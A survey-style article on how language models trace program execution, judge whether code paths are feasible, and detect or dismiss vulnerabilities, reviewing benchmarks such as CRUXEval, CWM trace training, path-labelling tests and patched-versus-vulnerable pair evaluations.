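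| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under this formula, a model that seems nearly perfect on single statements can be unreliable on a loop that runs a thousand times. The formula also implies that modest improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model is likely to trace without error. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless trace falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693.

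However, steps are often not independent or equally hard. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a Python method will probably get it wrong every time. In an extreme case, a model might get every step wrong in one program out of 100 and every step right in the other 99. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, but it would trace 99% of the programs perfectly, whatever their length.

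One mistake can also make every later state wrong, even if the model makes no others. If it gets a value wrong at step 10 of a 100-step run, for example, the last 91 states may all be wrong. The share of correct states would then greatly underestimate the model's accuracy per step. To estimate p, researchers need to look at steps where the model started from a correct state.

pⁿ is also not the probability of a correct final answer, because a model can recover from a mistake or take a shortcut, as in the previous section. If the formula described final answers well, doubling the number of steps would at least double the odds of an error. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* estimated a far smaller increase, although its estimate excluded the overall difference between the benchmark's short and long runs.

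### Training a model on execution traces

If models make mistakes because they have mostly seen code as text, one remedy is to train them on records of what code does when it runs. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, did this with Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters. They collected traces from more than 120 million Python functions, generating inputs partly at random and partly with another language model, and recording the local variables after each line. They added traces of about 33,000 solutions to programming contests and of the tests in more than 21,000 software projects. They trained CWM on these traces between its general training on text and its final tuning.

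A trace alternates between the program state and the line that Python is about to run. For `first_byte(0, "fast")`, the example from the first section, it would contain the following information:

| Event | Local variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|---|
| call | n = 0, mode = "fast" | `def first_byte(n, mode):` |
| line | unchanged | `buf = None` |
| line | buf = None, others unchanged | `if n > 0:` |
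| line | unchanged | `if mode == "fast" and n > 0:` |
| line | unchanged | `return 0` |
| return | | `return 0`, with the value 0 |

The real format uses special marker tokens and writes the variables as a dictionary, with dots for unchanged values. Given the source code and a starting point, CWM predicts the whole sequence of states and lines. The last column, read from top to bottom, is the execution path. Writing `return buf[0]` in the fifth row would be a hallucinated path, while writing that `buf` was a block of bytes in the third row would be a state error. Because the trace shows lines and states separately, CWM is useful for studying which of the two errors comes first.

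The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. A model trained only on them would get few examples of code in which a branch depends on a configuration setting or on what another part of the program did earlier. Meta's team also had a language model retell about 75 million traces in ordinary English, and dropped those where the model's final output differed from the real one. They hoped this would help CWM use what it had learned when reasoning in words.

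CWM predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it reasoned freely before answering. In *Debugging code world models*, Babak Rahmani, then at Microsoft Research, had the same model write out full traces, and it scored the 85% mentioned earlier. The two tests used different prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, CWM seems to predict outputs less accurately when it simulates every line than when it reasons freely, even though Meta trained it to simulate every line.

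These scores do not isolate the benefit of training on traces, because CWM also learned from about 3 million records of AI agents working on software and from reinforcement learning on code and mathematics problems. Either could have raised its scores. Evidence from other models is mixed. Meta's team cites a 2025 paper by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues as evidence that traces help models write and understand code. Rahmani cites the same paper as finding that models learned to produce long, accurate traces but improved little at writing code. Rahmani also reports that a study by Zhang and colleagues found that training on traces of human-written functions could make performance worse, and that two other studies found mixed benefits.

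### Errors on text

Rahmani sorted CWM's wrong answers by the type of value the program returned. Strings, Python's type for text, made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the 114 wrong answers. Lists made up 25% of the outputs but only 9% of the wrong answers. The pattern was similar on HumanEval, where strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, though there were only 32 wrong answers.

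The type of the output does not always identify the cause. One of the failed programs returned a string, but Rahmani put the failure down to a loop that removed items from a list while going through it. To separate the type of data from the rest of the program, Rahmani tested chains of small functions, in which each function received the result of the one before. One chain put hyphens between the letters of "qgjucy" and then twice applied a function that alternates lower and upper case. (The result is "q-g-j-u-c-y" because every letter falls on a position that the function makes lower case.)

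Before building the chains, Rahmani tested CWM on 25 string functions separately and kept the 15 it got right at least 90% of the time. Its average accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%. The table compares CWM's results on 100 chains of each length with the values of pⁿ predicted from that average.

| Functions in the chain | CWM's accuracy | Prediction from 95.3% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
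| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

CWM did much worse than the formula predicts, and its accuracy fell more with each added function. It gave over a third fewer correct answers with five functions than with four. Later functions in a chain are probably harder because they receive the output of earlier ones, which may be longer and stranger than the text in the separate tests.

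CWM made no mistakes on chains of five functions with other types of data. Rahmani tested 10 chains for each of seven types: truth values, bit operations, arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries. A model with a true accuracy of about 75% could still get all ten right, so the result for each type is weak evidence, but 70 out of 70 is clearly better than 25%.

Rahmani concludes that the representation of text is the main problem, since the chains had the same structure for every type. However, the functions in the chains differed in difficulty. The arithmetic functions did things like doubling a number or changing its sign, and some of the others returned their input unchanged. Several string functions looped over every character, for example to remove the vowels or shift each letter along the alphabet. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much work each function does.

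### Tokens that hide characters

The proposed cause is tokenization, the way a model divides text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, merges characters that often appear together, so the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what surrounds them.

One CRUXEval program uses Python's `rsplit` method to split the text "a-.-.b" at each "-." separator. The separator occurs twice in a row, so the correct result is "a", an empty string, and "b". CWM's answer was "a", "-" and "b".

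The separator "-." on its own is a single token, number 14863. In the longer text "a-.-.b", the tokenizer produces tokens 64, 12, 12898, 13 and 65, for "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". Token 14863 is missing because the tokenizer has joined the full stop of the first separator to the hyphen of the second. To find the two copies of "-.", the model would have to derive them from the spelling of each token.

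This is a convincing account of why `rsplit` is difficult for the model, and CWM's success with single characters fits it. But Rahmani did not train a version of the model that reads individual characters, which would be the most direct test. The closest experiment tested CWM on rewritten versions of the programs it had failed on, which stored intermediate results in extra variables and replaced some string operations with loops over individual characters. CWM's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CRUXEval, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points on the string chains.

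The small gain on the chains is only weak evidence against the tokenization explanation. The character loops replaced only operations that search for a single character, so they would not have helped with the two-character separator in the `rsplit` example or with most of the functions in the chains. The larger gain on CRUXEval does not clearly support the explanation either, because the extra variables could have helped for reasons unrelated to tokens.

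Errors on text matter for finding bugs because programs often branch on text. A model that splits a file path or web address incorrectly may then follow the wrong branch when the program checks the result.

### Runs that are too long to write down

Traces also use a lot of tokens, because the model writes a state for every line. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, CWM reached the limit on 0.8% of the CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of the HumanEval programs, nearly as many as the 4.5% of HumanEval programs where it gave a wrong answer.

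Most of these cases involve long loops, but one looks like a hallucinated path. The program contains this loop:

```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

Rahmani's catalogue of failures attributes the endless trace to the growing list. But `numbers[index:]` creates a copy before the loop starts, so inserting items into the original list does not make the loop longer. The real program finishes and returns a list of three numbers, so the infinite loop seems to have existed only in CWM's trace.

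Recording the state less often would save tokens, but the model would then have to track several updates without writing them down, which is the situation the theory of TC⁰ describes. Rahmani reports that in related experiments by Siems and colleagues (2026), transformers lost accuracy faster than a type of recurrent network when the traces showed the state less often.

### Inventing the next instruction

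Rahmani used the S₅ problem to test long runs without the complications of text. Each program assigned whole numbers to five variables, then rearranged the values 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times. CWM wrote a full trace, and an answer counted as correct only if all five final values were right.

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer, and it collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. GPT-5's accuracy also fell with length, but it was instructed to output only the final values, so the comparison with CWM is not fair.

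The limit on transformers cannot explain CWM's collapse. CWM wrote the state after every line, so each step required only one rearrangement of five visible values. Rahmani inspected the traces and found that the mistakes typically began when the model wrote an instruction that was not the next one in the program.

A shorter example with three variables shows what happened. The variables a, b and c start as 6, 6 and 8, and the program runs these two lines:

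```python
a, b, c = b, c, a
a, b, c = b, a, c
```

CWM copied the first line and correctly updated the values to 6, 8 and 6. For the second line, it wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which does not appear in the program, and updated the values to 6, 6 and 8. Those values are correct for the line it wrote, but the real second line gives 8, 6 and 6.

Rahmani then repeated the test but inserted the correct instruction at each step, so CWM had to predict only the values. Its accuracy was still 90% after 128 rearrangements. If errors were independent and each state built on the model's previous one, that would mean about 99.92% accuracy per update, or one mistake in roughly 1,200 updates.

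Both versions of the test used the same programs and required the same states, but only one also required CWM to produce the next instruction. Most of the errors disappeared when it did not have to. This is good evidence that CWM's main weakness in this test was following the program's path, and that it could update values reliably when it knew which line to apply. The claim that wrong instructions caused most of the errors has weaker support on its own, because Rahmani based it on reading the traces and gives no count.

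However, these programs contain no branches or loops, so "following the path" only means moving to the next line of source code. CWM had to keep track of its position among up to 128 nearly identical lines and copy the right one. Real code is usually less repetitive, which should make this easier, but it also has conditions, function calls and exceptions, which the test does not cover.

The updates were also unusually easy, since they only moved existing numbers between variables. Abdollahi and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern on short programs that required arithmetic, where computation errors far outnumbered misjudged conditions. CWM's errors on strings were also mostly wrong values. These results are compatible if models tend to get values wrong when a single operation is difficult, and lose track of the execution path when the operations are easy but the run is long and repetitive.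 Testing this would require inserting the correct instructions into traces of ordinary programs with branches, using several models.

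## Experiments on telling possible paths from impossible ones

To check a bug report, a model has to decide whether any input would make the program take the reported path. Output prediction does not test this ability. Wang and colleagues measured it most directly in a November 2025 paper, since revised, which asked 14 models to find inputs that follow a given path and to judge whether a given path is possible. The best models were fairly good at finding inputs, but all the models were poor at recognising impossible paths, and several reasoning models rejected most of the possible ones.

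### Finding an input for a known path

Wang and colleagues ran solutions to programming-contest problems and recorded the execution paths, which averaged 233 statements and 103 branch decisions. They gave a model one path, with each branch outcome marked and each loop iteration numbered, and asked it to write an input that would make the program follow that path. They then ran the program on the model's input and counted the answer as correct only if the whole path matched, so guessing was of little use.

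OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 65.6% of the paths, Qwen3-thinking on 65.0% and DeepSeek-R1 on 64.4%. The test had roughly 500 paths, so these differences are too small to rank the three models. GPT-4.1, the best model without built-in reasoning, succeeded on 46.8%.

The advantage of reasoning models depended on the length of the path. On paths with fewer than 10 branches, both kinds of model did about equally well. Between 10 and 50 branches, the best reasoning models stayed above 60%, while the others fell below 40% once a path had more than 30. Beyond 50 branches, the results were erratic and mostly below 40% for every model. Since o4-mini got two thirds right overall, a minority of very long paths probably raises the average length, 103 branches, considerably.

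Models relied heavily on the branch outcomes in the prompt. o4-mini fell to 50.3% without the loop iteration numbers and to 20.0% without the branch outcomes as well, and every other model did worse. A model can in principle infer the outcomes, because the next statement in the path shows which side of the branch the program took. If `buf = bytearray(n)` comes straight after `if n > 0`, the condition was true. The models apparently could not make that inference reliably over a long path. This matters for bug reports, which rarely state the outcome of every branch.

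In one successful answer, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in a way close to symbolic execution. It inferred from the number of loop iterations that the input list had six elements, collected the conditions on the other values, tried numbers until they met those conditions, and checked its proposed input by tracing the program on it.

Two of the researchers also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's 180 failures and identified the first mistake in each. The most common, in 13 cases, was misinterpreting a library call, often on a queue or a heap. Seven failures began with a misread loop, and five began when the model misstated a branch outcome given in the prompt. Only one began with an arithmetic mistake, whereas Abdollahi and colleagues attributed almost half of the failures in output prediction to computation errors. A model that chooses its own input can pick small, convenient numbers, which may explain part of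 the difference.

The contest problems are public, so models could have memorised some solutions. Wang and colleagues checked this with o3-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023. Its accuracy was 52.8% on older problems and 46.9% on newer ones. Most models with later training data also scored lower on the newer problems, which had longer paths, so memorisation is probably not the main reason for the scores.

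A list of paths helped much less on ordinary software. The researchers took 255 functions from public Python projects whose existing tests covered 81.1% of the lines, and asked models to write more tests. With o4-mini's tests, coverage rose to 86.5% when the prompt included the paths and to 85.9% when it did not. The main obstacle was that only about half of the tests ran successfully.

### Judging whether a path is possible

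For the labelling task, Wang and colleagues took 120 contest programs that had crashed with a division by zero. They used software to collect paths through each program's control-flow graph, mostly without checking whether the branch conditions were compatible, and added 79 by hand. Two of the researchers then labelled 307 of the 2,010 paths as valid, 258 as infeasible, and 1,445 as valid until the program divided by zero (called "crash paths" in the table).

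| Model | Correct labels | Infeasible paths recognised | "Infeasible" answers that were right | Crash paths recognised | Programs with a crash path found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 6.6% | 28.8% | 95.9% | 120 |
| o3-mini | 64.5% | 40.3% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7% | 68.6% | 24.5% | 53.0% | 107 |
| o4-mini | 43.2% | 79.8% | 18.7% | 39.1% | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.2% | 96.5% | 18.4% | 26.6% | 77 |
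| Qwen3-thinking | 29.1% | 97.3% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 64 |
| Always answering "division by zero" | 71.9% | 0% | none given | 100% | 120 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest F1 on infeasible paths, at 0.36, while always answering "infeasible" would score 0.23. Qwen3-235B had the highest overall accuracy but recognised only 17 of the 258 infeasible paths, so using it to filter bug reports would have let nearly every hallucinated path through.

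DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite error. It caught 96.5% of the infeasible paths, but only 18.4% of the paths it called infeasible really were. Those percentages imply that it rejected about 1,350 paths, of which about 1,100 were feasible, or 63% of all the feasible paths in the test. Qwen3-thinking, o4-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss showed the same pattern, but o3-mini did not.

### How a rejected path hides a bug

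Wang and colleagues describe a program that tests `x % j` (the remainder when x is divided by j) inside a loop that starts with j = 0. This simplified version has the same fault:

```python
x = int(input())
for j in range(x):
    if x % j != 0:
        print(j)
```

For any x above zero, the program enters the loop, divides by zero and stops. DeepSeek-R1 located the error and explained it correctly but kept reasoning, starting step after step with "But wait". At first these steps agreed with the right answer. Then the model got stuck on whether the branch condition could hold, even though the program had already crashed by that point, and changed its answer to "invalid".

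If a review tool used the model to screen warnings, that answer would make it discard a correct warning. The tool could still find the bug through another path, but DeepSeek-R1 recognised no crash path in 43 of the 120 programs. This count doesn't measure false alarms, because every program contains the bug and a model that always answers "division by zero" would find it in all 120.

### Weaknesses in the test

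Only 13% of the paths were infeasible, which lowers the precision of any model that sometimes rejects feasible paths. With equal numbers of feasible and infeasible paths and the same error rates, DeepSeek-R1's precision would be about 60% instead of 18.4%. The imbalance does not affect the share of feasible paths that DeepSeek-R1 rejected, which was 63%.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more balanced test with only the 307 valid and 258 infeasible paths. Always answering "valid" would be right 54% of the time, and the six models they tested scored between 51.5% and 60.7%. DeepSeek-R1 still rejected 72% of the valid paths, and DeepSeek-V3, the model without built-in reasoning that R1 was built from, rejected 69%. These results suggest that none of the six models could do the task reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that reasoning models fell behind on this test, but R1 and o4-mini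 both scored higher than Qwen3-235B.

The label for crash paths is also ambiguous. The software that collected the paths did not stop at a division by zero, so a listed path can continue past the statement where the program crashes. In the example above, a path might list the test `x % j != 0` as true and then `print(j)`. No run can follow this path, because the program crashes before the test has an outcome. The whole path is therefore infeasible by the usual definition, and also by the prompt's description of a valid path as one whose branch conditions can all be satisfied. The prompt does reserve a separate label for paths that are valid "UNTIL" a division by zero, but there is still reasonable doubt about which label applies, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer over this point.

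When the researchers removed the infeasible paths and the "infeasible" label, DeepSeek-R1 recognised 58% of the crash paths, up from 27% in the main test, so many of its earlier misses depended on having that label available. The ambiguity cannot explain why it still called the other 42% valid, or why it rejected most of the valid paths in the test that contained no crash paths. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would cut each path off at the crash and ask only whether the program can get that far.

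### Longer reasoning and accuracy

DeepSeek-R1 labelled 46.8% of the paths correctly when its chain of thought was shorter than 3,000 tokens, and 26.5% when it was longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that overthinking may be one of the causes, as in the example where the model abandoned a correct answer. Alternatively, difficult paths may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

To separate the two explanations, they grouped the paths by length. In another analysis, they grouped them by how many of nine models without built-in reasoning had labelled them correctly. In every group, accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer. Among the shortest paths, accuracy was 84% for the quarter with the shortest reasoning and 26% for the quarter with the longest.

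These comparisons do not establish the cause, because paths in the same group can still differ in difficulty. The number of other models that succeeded is also a poor measure of how hard a path is for DeepSeek-R1. R1 was right on 44% of the paths that three or fewer other models got right, but on only 29% of the paths that four to six got right.

The groups also mix the three labels. DeepSeek-R1 was right on almost all the infeasible paths but on about a quarter of the crash paths. If it usually finds contradictions quickly, its short answers will be accurate just because many of them are about infeasible paths. Wang and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis separately for each label.

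Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty better. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared ten answers per question and found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell. Even so, an answer may be long because the model made an early mistake and struggled to recover. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that 71% of 312 long chains of thought contained an explicit reconsideration, such as "wait", and that accuracy was 12% lower in those. Reconsidering could make correct answers wrong, but the difference could also arise because models reconsider mainly when they are already struggling. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall on mathematics problems, and warns against treating it as evidence that longer reasoning does not help.

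A direct test of overthinking would interrupt a model at several points as it reasons about the same path and make it answer each time. If accuracy fell as the model continued, overthinking would be the likely cause. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, and they give only one example of a model losing the right answer. In their task of finding inputs, long reasoning clearly went with better results, perhaps because a model can check a proposed input by tracing it. A model that judges a path impossible has no input to trace.

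### Dependence is easier than feasibility

*CORE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which parts of a program can affect which others, a simpler skill that path analysis needs. One part can affect another through a data dependence, where one variable's value is used to compute another's, or a control dependence, where a condition decides whether a line runs. The benchmark, usually written CoRe, has 12,553 questions about 180 functions in C/C++, Java and Python. Ten models were tested on a subset of 1,584 questions.

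Models were good at deciding whether a dependence exists between two program elements, with an F1 of 92.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 91.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also had to give the chain of steps that connects the two elements. Gemini's answers to this were fully correct 84.0% of the time and o3's 72.8%, while no other model got above about 60%. The hardest task was to list everything that affects a given variable or line, and the best result was Gemini's 50.3%.

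In the prompt shown on their poster, Xie and colleagues tell models to assume that every branch can go either way and not to rule out paths. By that rule, the read of `buf` at line 5 of `first_byte` depends on the `None` at line 1, because the condition at line 2 might be false and the one at line 4 true, which is the infeasible path from the first section. CoRe therefore measures something like basic data-flow analysis, and a model could get a perfect score without detecting that two conditions contradict each other.

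Some of the results still help explain errors about paths. As the number of conditions in a function rose, the share of correct chains dropped by 24 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude 3.7's F1 fell by 49.5 points when the influence ran from a later line back to an earlier one, as it can in a loop. Xie and colleagues also found that models were more likely to claim a dependence when asked for the chain as well as a yes or no. Asking a model for the path to a suspected bug could have a similar effect, although CoRe did not test that.

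### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the path-labelling experiment with models released in 2026. The nearest test is in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), which uses 500 short C programs from a competition for verification software. For 100 of them, the models had to judge whether any run can call a certain error function, and the right answer is yes for 50. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off but were prompted to go through the code step by step.

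| Model | Correct when no run reaches the call | Correct when some run does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5% | 67.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.5% | 52% |

All 14 models did worse when the call was reachable. In one run, they together missed 241 reachable calls and wrongly reported only 26 unreachable ones as reachable. This is a much better result than in the labelling task, but the questions differ. Bayer and colleagues gave the model a whole program and left it to find a route to the call, so a model that finds none will naturally answer that the call is unreachable.

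They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the missed calls by cause. By its classification, the models had overlooked the relevant case in 88 of the 241, reasoned wrongly in 79, and noticed the problem but dismissed it in 50. The last group resembles DeepSeek-R1's mistake with the division by zero. This program caused one of the misses:

```c
void f(int n) {
  if (n < 3) return;
  n--;
  f(n);
  reach_error();
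}
```

The program starts with `f(4)`, which calls `f(3)`, which calls `f(2)`. The call to `f(2)` returns immediately, and `f(3)` then continues to `reach_error()`. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, answered that the program never reaches `reach_error()`, apparently because it treated the return from `f(2)` as the end of the run.

Bayer and colleagues also tried to reduce such misses with training. They ran a symbolic execution engine on open-source C code and trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, on 3,208 of the resulting traces, all of which led to a bug. With reasoning switched on, training raised the share of violations the model found across all five types of question in the benchmark from 48.0% to 67.3%, but lowered its accuracy on correct programs from 85.4% to 78.0%. Reasoning had not helped the 8B model find violations before this training, but it raised the overall accuracy of the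 larger Qwen3-32B from 76.2% to 86.5%. More reasoning did not generally make models worse on these questions.

### Real bugs that models dismissed

Models also wrongly reject paths when they screen warnings about real software. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, used 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, 105 of which pointed to real bugs. With a plain prompt, four models dismissed between 16% and 38% of the real bugs. DeepSeek-R1 dismissed the fewest, but it also kept 71% of the false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's strong tendency to reject paths in Wang and colleagues' test is therefore not fixed, and probably depends on how the prompt frames the question.

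Newer models make the same error on difficult code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested several methods of using GPT-5.5 to screen 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, which included 40 confirmed bugs. The model dismissed 11 to 18 of those bugs, depending on the method.

One bug in their paper shows how convincing a wrong rejection can be. A driver has an array with room for 16 numbers. It refuses any requested count above 16, copies the count into `n`, and writes `n` numbers to the array in a loop. The check seems to make the loop safe, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers dismissed the warning. But the count is a 64-bit number that an attacker controls, and `n` has only 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, and becomes 17 when the program drops the upper 32 bits. The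 loop then writes one element past the end of the array.

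## Evaluations of vulnerability detection on benchmarks and whole projects

Most benchmarks for vulnerability detection score only whether a model correctly labels a piece of code as vulnerable or not. A model can therefore score well while describing paths the program cannot take. Some newer benchmarks also score the explanation, or check whether the model changes its answer once a patch has removed the flaw, and models do much worse on these. On whole projects, researchers have to read the reports one by one. In a 2025 trial and a January 2026 study, more than 80% of the reports they read were false, but both used models that are now old.

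### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Suppose `first_byte` lacks the guard `and n > 0`, and a model calls it faulty on the mistaken grounds that `bytearray(n)` can return `None`. The verdict is correct, but the execution path the model describes can't occur. A developer who trusted the explanation would add a check for `None` after line 3, and the function would still crash for n = 0 in fast mode.

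Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured how often verdicts and explanations differ in correctness. They collected 5,078 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from open-source projects and prepared a reference explanation of the cause for nearly all of them. They call these explanations expert-curated, but GPT-5 compiled them from each flaw's public description, the code change that fixed it and the developers' discussions. GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each explanation from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers annotated the cases that scored below 4 or had conflicting evidence.

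Ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged 114 samples and explained their verdicts. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the reference and found wrong reasoning behind 36.4% of the correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores above 60% when only the verdict counted, but below 50% when the explanation also had to match.

The researchers checked 200 of the explanations that GPT-5 had rejected and disagreed with it on six. They did not do the same check on explanations it had accepted, so the real share of wrong reasoning could be higher. Their scoring also gave full credit for calling patched code safe, whatever the reason.

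A model can give a wrong explanation without hallucinating a path. It may describe a feasible path but blame the wrong line, or point to another flaw that is also real. Lu and colleagues derived 12 types of error from the 200 rejected explanations. One is misjudging control flow, including whether a block of code can run. Another is ignoring a check that rules the flaw out, which is the mistake in the false report on `buf`. Misread code and faulty logic were much more common than invented variables or functions.

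### Rewriting code without changing what it does

If a model follows the logic of a program, changes in style should not affect its answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial C and C++ programs with known flaws. They marked the lines responsible for each flaw and rewrote only the others, using 26 kinds of change that should preserve the program's behaviour. They compiled every rewritten program and had three language models vote on whether it still did the same thing.

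The F1 score for reasoning fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points across the ten models. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it fell by an average of 14.5 points. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original code | Rewritten code | Original, flaw type named | Rewritten, flaw type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
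| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23% on the rewritten programs without the hint and 80% with it. It could apparently follow most of the rewritten code when told what to look for, so much of its loss probably came from looking for the wrong thing rather than from failing to trace the program. Memorisation may also have raised the scores on the original programs, because Juliet has been public for years.

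### Training a model to show what each step depends on

Lu and colleagues also developed a training method called DAGVUL. It teaches a model to write its analysis as a graph of numbered steps, in which each conclusion has to cite the steps it depends on. One of their examples is a C function that copies user input into a buffer of 100 bytes if a check called `is_safe` returns 0:

```c
char buffer[100];
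char* input = get_user_data();
if (is_safe(input) == 0) {
    strcpy(buffer, input);
}
```

The analysis starts with facts from the code, such as the size of the buffer. It then shows that `is_safe` only checks for "../" and ignores the length of the input. It ends with a conclusion for each side of the branch. If the input does not contain "../" and has at least 100 characters, the copy overflows the buffer. If the input contains "../", the program never makes the copy. These conclusions are close to path conditions written in English.

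Lu and colleagues first trained two small models on 8,157 such graphs. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model when all its steps led to a conclusion and when DeepSeek-R1 judged that the conclusion matched the reference. They report an average gain of 18.9% in reasoning F1 over the methods they compared.

The gain over an ordinary chain of thought was smaller. On 114 test samples, Qwen3-8B scored 65.7% when simply prompted to reason step by step and 71.0% after DAGVUL training. The published percentages imply that its false alarms fell from 33 to 3, but also that the number of flaws it both found and explained correctly fell from 44 to 33. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the trained model scored 75.5%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result (76.1%). With so few samples, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

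The training does not check whether the conditions in a graph can all be true at once. A graph for the false report on `buf` could include a source for every step and still describe an infeasible path.

### Vulnerable code against its patched version

A patch often fixes a flaw by adding one check that makes the dangerous path infeasible, as the guard `and n > 0` does in `first_byte`. The vulnerable and patched versions then differ by only a few characters, so a model that judges code by its general appearance will give the same answer for both.

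This makes pairs a good test of whether a model follows conditions. A model that calls everything vulnerable never gets a whole pair right, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. When Lu and colleagues required a correct explanation for both versions, even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on fewer than 30% of pairs. Some patches work differently, for example by enlarging a buffer, so not every failure on a pair is a mistake about a path.

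Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used pairs of vulnerable and patched functions to study fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Their test framework, TrapEval, contains about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One dataset combines these with 19,418 patched versions, and the other with the same number of unrelated safe functions. The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once to give only a verdict and once to write out their reasoning first. GPT-5.4 was shown the correct label and wrote the example reasoning for the second version.

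The models did well when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. Qwen3-8B, trained to give only a verdict, flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the safe ones. The next table shows how models with this training did on patched code.

| Model | Verdict only: vulnerable code flagged | Verdict only: patched code flagged | With reasoning: vulnerable code flagged | With reasoning: patched code flagged |
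|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4% | 94.8% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning greatly reduces false alarms on patched code but makes models miss more flaws. The table suggests that the models mainly learned to label code "vulnerable" less often. A model that could tell the versions apart would flag vulnerable code much more often than patched code, but the difference was only 2 to 3 percentage points without reasoning and 3 to 6 points with it.

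Training directly on pairs helped a little. The best model trained this way classified 58.3% of functions correctly, but always answering "vulnerable" would score about 56%, because the dataset contains more vulnerable functions than patched ones.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, Huang and colleagues could say only that the labels in their source datasets are more than 50% accurate, and even a perfect model would score poorly against wrong labels. Second, the models trained to give only a verdict flagged 80% to 85% of vulnerable functions in one test set but about 97% in the other, although both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, the second test set would include functions the models had seen in training, and a model might then flag a patched function because it closely resembles a vulnerable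 one it had memorised.

Reasoning made the models less sensitive to edits that don't change what the code does. Huang and colleagues renamed functions, added comments and inserted code that can never run, such as a block under `if (0)`. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the models that gave only a verdict, but by at most about 1 point for nearly all the models that reasoned first.

### Flaws that no run reaches

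Li, Branco and colleagues (2025), in *SV-TrustEval-C*, tested models on flaws that sit on a path the program never takes. They started with 377 files from Juliet, each containing a safe and an unsafe version of a function. They generated variants with extra branches that make the program run the safe version, the unsafe version, or neither.

The benchmark has 9,401 multiple-choice questions. Structural questions ask whether one part of the code can affect another, much like the questions in CoRe. Semantic questions ask whether a variant triggers the flaw, which branch condition would avoid it, or what type of flaw it has. Of the 11 models, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the structural questions with 69%, followed by GPT-4-turbo with 63%. On the semantic questions, Llama scored 26% and GPT-4-turbo 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the prompt included worked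 examples, Llama's score rose to 45%, while GPT-4-turbo's fell to 28%.

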